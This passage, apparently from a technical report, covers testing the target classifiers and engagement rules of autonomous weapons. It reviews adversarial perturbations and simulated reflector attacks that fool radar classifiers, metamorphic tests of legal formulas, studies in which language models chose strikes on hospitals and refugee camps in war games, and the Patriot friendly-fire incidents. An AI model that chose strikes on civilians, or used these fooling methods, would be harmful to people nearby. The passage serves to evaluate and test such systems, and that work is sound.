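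The consequences for an engagement rule depend on which training images are missing. A classifier trained on steep views of trucks but not of launchers will tend to take launchers for trucks, and with the opposite gap it will tend to take trucks for launchers. Shaya describes such errors as confident misidentifications, but he reports only labels, not scores, so a release threshold of 0.95 might have stopped some of them. Since a system usually knows the angle of each image, he proposes that it refer the case to an analyst whenever the nearest training angle for a candidate vehicle is too far from that angle.

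### Classifiers that recognise the background

A network can identify most MSTAR vehicles from images with the vehicle removed. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of 128 by 128 images and trained a network on the remaining border. It identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. He then repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, and also trained networks on the vehicle alone.

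| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

Researchers have known about this problem in MSTAR since 2004. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes it to how the images were collected and to the tendency of networks to learn texture instead of shape. SARATR-X scored 79% on MSTAR and 68% on ATRNet-STAR from backgrounds alone, higher than Shaya's main network, even though its earlier radar training might have taught it to concentrate on vehicles.

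Shaya trained a separate network for each column, so the 73% shows only that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle. A network given the whole image may not use that information. The results on new scenes are better evidence that it does, because removing the background there raised accuracy by eight points. Shaya also cites an experiment by Belloni and colleagues on a classifier already trained on whole images. Removing the background cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as hiding the target did, though part of the drop could be because the altered images looked unlike those it was trained on.

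*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) deliberately added background noise that differed by vehicle type to its training images. The classifier scored 99.9% on test images with the same kind of noise and 82.2% on clean ones. A test will not reveal a flaw like this if the training and test images share it.

Reliance on the background can also make a rule look robust. Suppose a launcher's score depends on the field where it is parked. Testers cover the launcher with netting, then mud, then fresh paint, and the score stays between 0.95 and 0.97. They may wrongly conclude that the rule tolerates camouflage. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) call this "negative robustness" in *SRAW-Attack*. Testers can check for it by removing the launcher from the image. If the score is still 0.96, its stability is no evidence that the rule recognised a launcher. They should also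 test the same launcher against other backgrounds, where the score ought to stay the same.

### Digital perturbations

A digital perturbation changes the pixel values in an image after the sensor has produced it. An enemy would need access to the data inside the weapon to do this, so tests that use digital perturbations are better at exposing weaknesses in a classifier than at predicting what will happen in combat.

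Zhang and colleagues attacked eight networks that had classified between 96.2% and 99.7% of their MSTAR test images correctly. They used nine attack methods, eight from earlier work and one of their own, all with access to each network's parameters. On average, the methods changed between 70% and 79% of the labels that had been correct. The strongest method reduced one network's accuracy from 99.4% to about 29%. Zhang and colleagues report the size of the perturbations only as image-quality scores, which correspond to a typical change of roughly 7 to 12 of the 255 brightness steps. They also divided MSTAR at random into training and test images, so the accuracy before the attacks is probably too high.

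Zhang and colleagues then tried three defences on one of the networks. Without a defence, the strongest attack changed 82% of the network's correct labels. Adversarial training, which uses perturbed images in training, reduced this to 63%. Randomized smoothing reduced it only to 80%, and compressing the images to 79%. They write that the defences made every attack less effective, but their figures show that smoothing made three of the nine slightly more effective. They do not report how accurate the defended network was on clean images, so a buyer could not tell from these results whether any of the defences was worth having.

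### Objects placed near the target

An enemy can change the scene without any access to the weapon's software. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated the effect of small metal reflectors on and around the vehicles in MSTAR images. Without the reflectors, their main classifier labelled 99.6% of its test images correctly. Four reflectors, arranged by an optimization program without advance information about the radar's viewing angle, changed 69.1% of the labels that had been correct. Three reflectors changed 40.7% and eight changed 82.2%.

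Four reflectors in random positions changed only 7.4% of the labels. A tester who tried only random arrangements might conclude that the classifier tolerates clutter well, but would learn little about how it performs when an opponent chooses the arrangement.

All of this happened in simulation, and Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack physically against a synthetic aperture radar. They added the calculated echoes to existing images, which leaves out most of the ways a vehicle and a nearby reflector affect each other's echoes, and they had to assume how bright the reflectors would appear. The classifier had also been trained on some of the test images, which probably made those images' labels harder to change. Brignac and colleagues' smoothing over generated views did fairly well against simulated false reflections, but they did not test it against this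 attack.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst errors that small perturbations can cause:

minimise over θ: average of [ max *ℓ*(*f*(*x′*; θ), *y*) over all *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct label and *ℓ* measures the error. For every image, the training program searches within distance ε for the perturbation that makes the error largest. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the perturbed image.

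In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three networks in this way, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. They tested the networks with a longer search for harmful perturbations within the same limit.

| Network | MSTAR, clean | MSTAR, perturbed | FUSAR-Ship, clean | FUSAR-Ship, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% |
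| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 52.1% | 41.8% |

Of the three networks, the one most accurate on clean MSTAR images was eight points less accurate than another on perturbed ones, so a buyer who compared only clean accuracy would not have chosen the most robust network. The table includes no ordinarily trained networks, so it doesn't show how much the training reduced clean accuracy. Lemeire and colleagues' ordinarily trained version of AlexNet scored 99.7% on MSTAR, seven points more than the version in the table, but they divided the images differently and used different training settings.

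Experiments in other fields have measured the cost directly:

- In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), which concerns software that recognises locations from camera images, three rounds of ordinary adversarial training cost two models 9.5 and 6.9 points of clean accuracy. A modified method kept the loss below five points at its most robust setting, where the models still got 47% and 55% of perturbed images right.
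- In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a network for small photographs got 82.1% right on clean images and 50.7% under the strongest attack. Training with larger perturbations lowered the first figure to 77.6% and raised the second only to 50.9%.
- In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), clean accuracy rose by 0.4% and accuracy under attack by between 4.7% and 18.6%. The training data were sparse, and the perturbed examples may have served as extra data.

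Military datasets are often small, so engineers cannot assume that adversarial training will or won't reduce the accuracy of a weapon's classifier. They have to train the classifier with and without adversarial examples and compare the results. The comparison matters because a loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs affects every flight, while the added robustness helps mainly when somebody is trying to deceive the weapon.

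Making a network robust requires extra computing, mostly during training. Wickramasinghe and colleagues' program took ten search steps for every training image. Each step needs about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. Robust networks also often need to be larger, but this need not slow a weapon down. The researchers shrank their AlexNet from 228 to 12.5 megabytes and ran it on a specialised chip in about 0.2 milliseconds per image. Its accuracy on perturbed MSTAR images fell by only about two percentage points.

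There are also faults that adversarial training does not fix. If every training image of a launcher shows the same field, slightly perturbed copies will show it too, and the network can still learn to recognise the field instead of the launcher.

### From a wrong label to a wrong release

Many of the changed labels in these experiments would not change a release decision. For example, MSTAR includes two similar Soviet tanks, the T-62 and the T-72, and a weapon set to attack any tank would attack even if its classifier confused the two. Both Zhang and colleagues and Lemeire and colleagues count any wrong label as a successful attack on the classifier, so their figures include such confusions. The figures also include targets that the weapon would fail to recognize, an error that is bad for the side using the weapon but spares the people in the vehicle.

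For a legal reviewer, the most serious error is classifying a civilian vehicle as military. Neither dataset can test for this alone, because MSTAR has no civilian vehicles and ATRNet-STAR has no military ones. Liu and colleagues combined the two in the test with 50 vehicle types, but the military and civilian images come from different radars, countries and decades. A classifier could separate the images by the ground or the sharpness, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that it could distinguish civilian trucks from military ones parked beside them.

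Tracking can correct errors that last only a moment. The munition in the earlier example averages the "launcher" number over two seconds, which is 60 images if its camera takes 30 per second. If a truck normally gets 0.06 but gets 0.99 in three of those images, the average is 0.11 and the munition holds. At least 58 of the 60 images would have to get 0.99 for the average to reach 0.95. Fewer wrong images can change the outcome for a real launcher. If it normally gets 0.97 but gets 0.10 in three images, the average is 0.93 and the munition refers the case to a human.

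Averaging doesn't help if the cause of the error persists. A truck stays in front of the same field for the whole two seconds, and a steep viewing angle missing from the training data may last for an entire approach. The faults that Shaya found are therefore more worrying in a weapon than random noise, even though noise may change more labels in single images. His percentages apply to radar, however, and can't be assumed to hold for the munition's infrared camera.

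A second sensor can catch persistent errors if it does not make the same ones. Suppose a radar classifier and an infrared classifier each mistake 2% of trucks for launchers, and the munition is released only if both label the object a launcher. If the errors are independent, both classifiers are wrong about 0.04% of trucks, or one in 2,500. If half of each classifier's errors fall on the same trucks, both are wrong about 1%, 25 times as many. This could happen if engineers collected both sets of training images at the same site, or if the enemy built a decoy with a launcher's shape and heat. Testers therefore need to run both sensors on the same objects and count how often both fail.

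Using two different networks on the same radar image gives less protection. Lemeire and colleagues arranged reflectors to deceive one classifier, then tried the same arrangements on another with a different design. The arrangements changed 76.9% of the second classifier's correct labels, a larger share than for the first. Both classifiers had been trained on MSTAR. A classifier that used camera images would probably not make the same mistake, because the strong radar echoes that cause it have no equivalent in visible light.

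A human can also stop a wrong weapon release, but radar images make this difficult. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only well-trained and experienced people can see the subtle differences between them. Lemeire and colleagues expect users to depend on the software for this reason. An operator who sees a few bright points and the label "launcher" has little basis for overruling the label, whereas a clear camera picture might show that the vehicle is a bus.

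## Experiments with simulated engagement decisions

A weapon can recognise every vehicle correctly and still attack unlawfully, because the lawfulness of an attack also depends on who is nearby, what the attack would achieve and whether the people under attack have surrendered. To test how an engagement rule handles these factors separately from recognition, researchers can give it a description of the target and its surroundings, as numbers or a written report, and record whether it outputs release, hold or refer to a human.

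### Small changes that must alter the output

Suppose a weapon attacks groups of soldiers, and one group raises a white flag to surrender, which makes attacking them unlawful. If each pixel of the camera image covers 10 centimetres of ground, a flag half a metre square fills 25 pixels out of a million. Turning those pixels from black to white moves the image a Euclidean distance of 5. A large certified radius usually counts in a rule's favour, but if a verifier proved that the output is release for every image within a distance of 6 of the original, it would have proved that the weapon attacks the soldiers despite their flag.

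Written reports have the same problem. Adding one word can reverse a report's meaning, as when "the crew has surrendered" becomes "the crew has not surrendered", while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and keep the meaning.

Testers also need to check whether the sensor records the information the rule needs. An infrared camera measures heat, so a white flag may look the same as a brown one, and engineers cannot fix this by retraining the rule on more infrared images. If a rule does respond to white flags, an enemy who learns this can stop the weapon by waving one.

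### Comparing the outputs for two cases

In the white-flag case, testers know the correct output once the soldiers surrender. In many other cases they don't, because competent lawyers would disagree about whether the attack is lawful. Metamorphic tests still work in such cases, and two types are useful for engagement decisions.

An invariance test changes the input in a way that must not affect the output. The tester might reword a report, reorder its sentences or add an irrelevant detail, such as the weather in another province. A one-way test changes the input in a way that may move the output in only one direction. If expected civilian harm rises and nothing else changes, the output must never change from hold to release. With referral as a middle option, the output may stay the same or move towards hold, but not towards release.

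The result of either test is a violation rate:

violation rate = pairs whose outputs break the requirement / pairs tested

Here are six invented pairs:

| Test | Change | Output before | Output after | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Report reworded | Release | Release | No |
| Invariance | Sentences reordered | Release | Hold | Yes |
| Invariance | Irrelevant weather added | Hold | Hold | No |
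| One-way | Expected civilian deaths rise from 2 to 6 | Release | Hold | No |
| One-way | Expected civilian deaths rise from 0 to 3 | Hold | Release | Yes |
| One-way | Expected civilian deaths rise from 1 to 12 | Release | Release | No |

The violation rate is one in three for both tests. In the last pair, 12 deaths may well be excessive, but the one-way test can't detect that. A rule that ignored civilians would pass every one-way test, so testers also need pairs in which the output has to change, like the white flag pair.

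The one-way violation rate can also be misleadingly low, because pairs that start with release can't violate the requirement. Their output can't move any further in the prohibited direction. If a tester runs 200 pairs, 160 of which start with release, and finds six violations, the violation rate is 3% across all pairs but 15% among the 40 that could have failed. A report should give both figures.

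Keeping everything else equal is hard. If a report of five people at a depot becomes a report of fifty, a reader may suspect that the depot is a market, which changes the military advantage too. Testers need somebody to check that the scenarios in each pair differ only as intended. The checkers also have to avoid contested comparisons. Any commander would agree that ten civilian deaths are worse than five, so that pair makes a fair one-way test, but commanders might disagree about whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel.

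### A targeting system with explicit legal tests

Both comparisons come from *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), which describes a hypothetical targeting system with 13 modules, based on the steps NATO commanders follow when they plan an attack.

The system starts by listing the available options. Each option is a combination of a target, a weapon, its ammunition and a way of delivering it. A distinction module removes every option aimed directly at people or objects that the law protects. Another module predicts the possible results of each remaining option, with their probabilities. An evaluation module then gives every result a score for military advantage and a score for the well-being of civilians, which falls as harm rises. The expected score of an option is the average over its possible results:

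expected score = sum of (probability of each result × score of that result)

Separate modules use these expected scores for three legal tests. The first checks proportionality, and the second, minimisation, looks for the option with the best balance of advantage and harm. The third comes from Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions: when several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Two more modules check options against weapons treaties and the commander's own goals. The system ranks the options that pass all the tests by military advantage, and if none pass, it does not attack.

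Zurek and colleagues want the legal tests to be explicit formulas, so that people can check afterwards why an option passed. Other parts may be learned. For example, people could score many possible results, and engineers could train a model to predict those scores. A commander could also delegate only some of the tests, such as minimising harm, and carry out the rest personally.

The paper describes a design and reports no trials of it, but its formulas are precise enough to check with metamorphic tests. An earlier version, by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, accepts an option as proportionate if:

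incidental harm / military advantage ≤ *p*

where *p* is the limit beyond which harm is excessive. This passes one-way tests for both inputs, since more harm makes approval harder and more advantage makes it easier. The 2023 version uses the civilian score in place of harm. As printed, it accepts an option if:

expected military advantage ≤ *p* × expected civilian score

More harm still makes approval harder, because it lowers the civilian score, but more military advantage now makes approval harder too. With *p* = 2 and a civilian score of 3, a strike with an advantage of 5 passes and one with an advantage of 7 fails, although both do the same harm. This is probably a mistake in rewriting the formula, because the minimisation test in the same paper treats advantage correctly. Raising the advantage in a single one-way test would have revealed the mistake.

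A reordering test reveals a fault in the earlier version. That version's formula for Article 57(3) compares two targets and selects the first if the advantages are similar and attacking the first would do less harm. Otherwise it selects the second, so when the advantages are not similar, the choice depends on the order in which the targets are listed.

Some faults would pass both tests. Zurek and colleagues write that the civilian score is "inversely proportional" to harm. If an engineer takes this literally and sets the score to 1 divided by the number of deaths, a strike that is certain to kill two civilians scores 0.5. A strike with equal chances of killing one civilian or 99 scores slightly better, at about 0.505, even though it kills 50 on average. A one-way test would not reveal this fault, because adding deaths to either strike still lowers its score.

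Testing the legal formulas alone is also not enough, because their inputs may come from a learned model. If that model scores a strike on a crowded street as safer for civilians than one on an empty street, even a correct proportionality test will approve the wrong strike. Zurek and colleagues consider this scoring the main technical and moral difficulty. Testers should therefore change the initial description of the situation and compare the final outputs. They should make some of these changes late, because Kwik and colleagues have the system repeat its legal tests until the attack can no longer be stopped. Introducing a white flag two seconds before that point would show whether the repetition works.

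### Weighing force protection against proportionality

Engineers may let an algorithm choose the weights when no formula settles how to balance two considerations. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) tried this in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* for an autonomous weapon that meets light armoured vehicles on patrol. They wanted to rank two scenarios by how favourable each is for using the weapon. In Scenario 1, protecting friendly forces matters most. Scenario 2 is more ethically complex, and the weapon is less likely to engage.

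The researchers did not run a full battlefield simulator. They drew 1,200 random samples to stand in for one, 300 for each combination of scenario and attribute. Force protection scored 15 on average in Scenario 1 and 8 in Scenario 2. Proportionality scored 4 and 10, where a higher score means that the weapon is more likely to have permission to engage. They then calculated the weights in three ways:

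| Source of the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each attribute's variance | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference in entropy between attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Comparison with an expert's figures | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The two methods that use only the data favour Scenario 1, and the method that includes an expert's figures favours Scenario 2. The ranking changes when the weight on force protection, *w*, satisfies 15*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 8*w* + 10(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 6/13, or about 0.46. Both data-driven weights are close to this value, so a small change in either could reverse the ranking.

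Akay and colleagues take the result as evidence that human judgement should be part of the process. The calculation supports a more troubling conclusion, that none of the three methods does what a commander would expect. The entropy method first calculates how each attribute's variance is split between the two scenarios. The split is 74% to 26% for force protection and 20% to 80% for proportionality. Akay and colleagues argue that an attribute deserves little weight if it varies equally in both scenarios, but their formula gives such an attribute the most weight because entropy is highest for an equal split. When there are only two attributes, the second method gives each a weight of 0.50 whatever the data.

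The third method compares the split in the data with a split that the expert supplied in advance, and gives more weight to the attribute for which the two differ more. For proportionality, the split was 20% to 80% in the data but 10% to 90% in the expert's estimate, so proportionality gets 93% of the weight. A more accurate estimate would have given proportionality less weight, and an exact match would have given it none. The ranking reverses when the expert's split is about 17% to 83%, so a small change in the estimate could reverse the advice without the expert knowing it.

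Akay and colleagues also assume that somebody has already found an acceptable way to measure proportionality, which is the hardest step. They suggest that an autonomous system could use the same weighting to decide whether to fire. If it does, testers should vary the expert's figures as carefully as they vary the sensor data.

### Language models in a simulated air war

Language models, which generate text in response to a written prompt, can take a situation as input without anyone first reducing it to two scores. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model directed six unnamed nations through 14 turns of a crisis in the air. Each nation chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, including five on civilian targets, such as a hospital or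 a refugee camp, and five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a power station.

Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Only the region changed, so the experiment resembles an invariance test.

| Per simulation | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
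| 95% confidence interval | 2.03 to 4.91 | 0.41 to 2.59 | 0.11 to 1.69 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about one-third and Gemini-2.5 in about one-sixth. Drinkall also assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of casualties, based on past attacks. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test of a single decision would not have shown this increase.

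Changing the region had no statistically significant effect on civilian strikes, but it did affect dual-use strikes. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and LLaMA-3.1 chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations for each model and region, the lack of a significant effect on civilian strikes is weak evidence of consistency. The design also can't give a violation rate, because two simulations may have developed so differently after the first turn that their later decisions can't be compared as a pair.

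Drinkall warns that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged the models to attack. All three models had the same list, so comparing them is more informative than looking at the totals. Like every other language model in this section, these were general-purpose models playing a game, and none was a release rule in a fielded weapon.

### Inconsistent advice in a crisis

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, let models answer in their own words. The prompt described a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked the models to advise the president. The five models, all now well behind newer ones, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

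Each of the five models answered the same prompt 20 times in each of 20 simulations. Software compared all 190 pairs of answers within a simulation, matching words by their meaning in context, and scored each pair from about 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. The researchers treated 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference. All the models scored above this level, and GPT-4 was the least consistent.

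Two answers can differ in text without differing in decision. One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. Both recommended diplomacy through the United Nations and neither recommended an attack. They disagreed about withdrawing a destroyer and spending $200 million on automated defences. That disagreement matters to a president, but if the only possible outputs had been release and hold, both answers would have counted as hold. Scores of this kind therefore can't be converted into a violation rate for an engagement rule.

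Much of the inconsistency came from temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. The main experiment used a temperature of 1. At 0.2, the answers were more alike but still differed in meaning. The researchers then set the temperature to zero for the OpenAI models and gave each one 20 rewordings of the same prompt. The answers varied about as much as they had at 0.2, except GPT-4's, which varied less.

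Shrivastava and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that for most of the models, rewording can cause more inconsistency than temperature does. Their results support this only for a second set of prompts, which also changed the crisis, the countries or the model's role, and only when compared with the lower temperatures. Different advice might be appropriate in a different crisis, as they partly concede. Their experiment does show that setting the temperature to zero will not make a model's advice consistent if officers phrase their questions differently.

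### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of that experiment with 2026 models. The closest military test is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. It reports that small models suited to battlefield hardware broke humanitarian law in almost 70% of cases at worst, while the best commercial models mostly complied. Compressing the models or removing information from the scenarios made performance much worse, while asking the models to reason step by step reduced violations.

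These figures measure whether an answer is lawful and are weak evidence of consistency. Li and colleagues removed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the tactical information, and a sensible adviser might well change its answer when so much is missing. Testers could instead remove only the evidence that a target is military, which may change the answer from release to hold but should never change it from hold to release. Removing evidence about nearby civilians might change hold to release, so a test that removes facts at random mixes the two effects.

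Civilian experiments from 2026 have better designs for measuring consistency. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) examines whether models give different advice when a prompt describes the same odds as gains or as losses. The researchers ran each version three times to compare the effect of the wording with the variation between identical runs. Changing gains to losses altered the advice of all seven models. In the three models chosen for closer study, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, advice differed substantially more often between wordings than between identical runs. An officer's report could likewise say that a strike would spare 90 of 100 civilians or that it would kill ten.

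*SecJev* (2026) measures how often small models that make cyber security decisions change their answers when questions are reworded. Across 1,400 pairs of original and reworded questions, the models changed between 1.6% and 4.6% of their answers, depending on model size. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but between 15 and 38 correct answers became wrong. The smallest model was only 39% accurate at identifying types of attack on vehicles before any rewording, so most of its unchanged answers on that task must have been wrong.

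*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports a much lower figure. It tested eight models at temperature zero on dilemmas about competing values, with five versions of each dilemma. A model gave the same answer to all five versions in only 57% to 69% of cases. At least three of the five answers always agreed, which the paper presents as somewhat reassuring. But if each dilemma has only two possible answers, as the pairs of values suggest, this would happen even if the model chose at random.

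Models may also react to alarming words more than to the facts. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when a model should ask a person before acting, separates the two by combining them in all four ways. The scenarios pair risky-sounding or neutral words with facts that make an action consequential or harmless. A military version might look like this:

| | Neutral word | Alarming word |
|---|---|---|
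| No civilians present | An empty warehouse that stores shells | An abandoned school that stores shells |
| Civilians present | A warehouse where 40 families shelter | A school where 40 families shelter |

A rule that reacts to the word "school" would hold in both cases on the right and release in both on the left, including the one with 40 families in the warehouse. In the original experiment, the results for ten models did not suggest a shared pattern of this kind. Alarming words made some models more cautious and others less cautious, so testers would have to check each model separately.

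### When experts contradict themselves

A learned rule can also acquire inconsistencies from the people who labeled its training data. Asking experts to compare considerations two at a time can reveal these inconsistencies. Kamps and Jassemi-Zargani (2021), in *Decision making in dynamic environments*, use such comparisons at a Canadian defence research centre to rate the threat from aircraft. Their comparisons rate altitude as twice as important as the time until the aircraft's closest approach, and that time as twice as important as range. Altitude should therefore be four times as important as range, but the comparisons put it at three times, a slight inconsistency.

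The usual measure for this is the consistency ratio:

consistency index = (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index / average index for random judgements

Here *n* is the number of considerations. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of judgements, which equals *n* if the judgements are perfectly consistent and is larger if they aren't. For the three considerations above, λ is about 3.009 and the index about 0.0046. The average index for random judgements about three considerations is 0.58, so the ratio is about 0.008. By convention, a ratio below 0.1 is acceptable.

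Now suppose an expert rates military advantage as three times as important as civilian harm, civilian harm as three times as important as speed, and speed as three times as important as military advantage. These judgements are circular. λ rises to 4.33 and the ratio to about 1.15, which is slightly less consistent than random answers. Engineers should return such judgements to the expert before using them for training.

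Judgements can have a low consistency ratio and still be wrong. Kamps and Jassemi-Zargani's published comparisons imply weights of 0.54 for altitude and 0.16 for range, but their list of weights gives 0.30 to altitude and 0.54 to range, so one of the two tables must be mislabelled. The consistency ratio cannot reveal this error because it does not depend on how the labels are arranged. Their training method would not reveal it either, because it uses the output of the expert's complete set of weights as the correct answer.

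The ratio also covers only one set of judgements at a time, so two experts can both be perfectly consistent and still disagree about how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth. If engineers mix their labels, the training data may approve a strike with eight expected deaths and reject one with five, although the advantage is the same. A model that fits these data closely will learn the contradiction. Testers can look for it by running one-way tests on the labels before training. They may prefer a rule that refers a case to a human when two reasonable commanders would disagree about it.

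### Simulated facts and real ones

Researchers set the expected civilian harm in a simulation, but in the field it has to be estimated, and the rule's output can be no better than that estimate. Better models would not remove all the uncertainty. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, compare the problem to tossing a coin. Many tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time, but they don't help to predict the next toss. Similarly, a strike with an expected toll of three may kill nobody or twelve people.

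Probasco and colleagues also cite research showing that few tactical models, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated. A simulator can predict where a missile will land much more reliably than whether a family will have left the building by then. It also includes only the behaviour that somebody programmed. Real soldiers may surrender by waving a shirt or walking towards a drone with their hands up, and a rule tested only on standard white flags could fail to respond to either.

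If a rule switches from holding fire to releasing a weapon because a realistic report mentions more civilians, the rule is faulty, and engineers can fix it without knowing how often such reports arrive. But the rate of such violations across simulated pairs of reports, like any failure rate measured in trials, applies only to the mix of cases tested.

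## Accident investigations, combat use and official surveys

Weapons in service encounter the real mix of cases, which a simulation can only approximate. However, armies often don't know what the correct output was in each case, and they publish little of what they do know. The best-documented failures also involve hand-written engagement rules. These failures can still help testers of learned rules, because they show how a rule's output leads to a shooting and how much a tester can miss by examining the rule alone.

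### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

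The classification rule was hand-written and used an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object answered an identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

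Identification equipment should have prevented the mistake. A battery sends an aircraft a radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the flight and found no problem. The board concluded that the aircraft's equipment had developed a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery.

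The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew less about the surrounding airspace. They followed their rules of engagement. The board describes the crew as fully trained, while a US Central Command report quoted by FlightGlobal calls them newly trained, and both may be true.

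The board also thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited to fire. The hand-written rule was therefore inconsistent, because it would probably have classified the same friendly aircraft differently at different points in an ordinary approach to an airfield. Testers could have looked for this fault before the war by replaying recorded landings with the identification replies removed and counting how often the computer classified the aircraft as a missile. A test using only real anti-radiation missiles would not have revealed the fault, and a rule with very broad criteria would probably have done well on it.

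The board made 12 recommendations. Those the Ministry of Defence lists include research into how the Tornado's identification equipment fails and closer coordination over airspace. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should complete an identification check after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every kind of failure. None of the listed recommendations changes Patriot's classification criteria, which the United States controlled. The board instead asked British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

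### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole invasion. Its full report is classified, but a summary is public. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

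Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and an American fighter that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Three people died in the two incidents. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the battery had been tracking the pilot's aircraft by mistake.

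The panel found that Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, a problem already seen in many training exercises. It also found that the air defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but did not suit airspace with many friendly aircraft. The panel recommended fixing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving information sharing and giving operators more control over the system's main actions.

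The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 of them. Friendly aircraft still made up two of the 11 targets in these engagements, or 18%, because there were so few enemy missiles. To bring this share down to 1% with the same mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles, Patriot could shoot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties. Demonstrating that rate by the zero-failure bound would take about 1.35 million sorties without Patriot shooting down a friendly aircraft, 33 times as many as the coalition flew.

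These figures are approximate, because some flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A learned rule would have the same problem. If a munition flies over a thousand farm trucks for every launcher, even a tiny error rate for trucks can make trucks a large share of what it strikes.

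The nine interceptions are weak evidence of Patriot's reliability against missiles. Even if all nine succeeded and were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate against such missiles would be about 28%.

### The airliner that the Vincennes shot down

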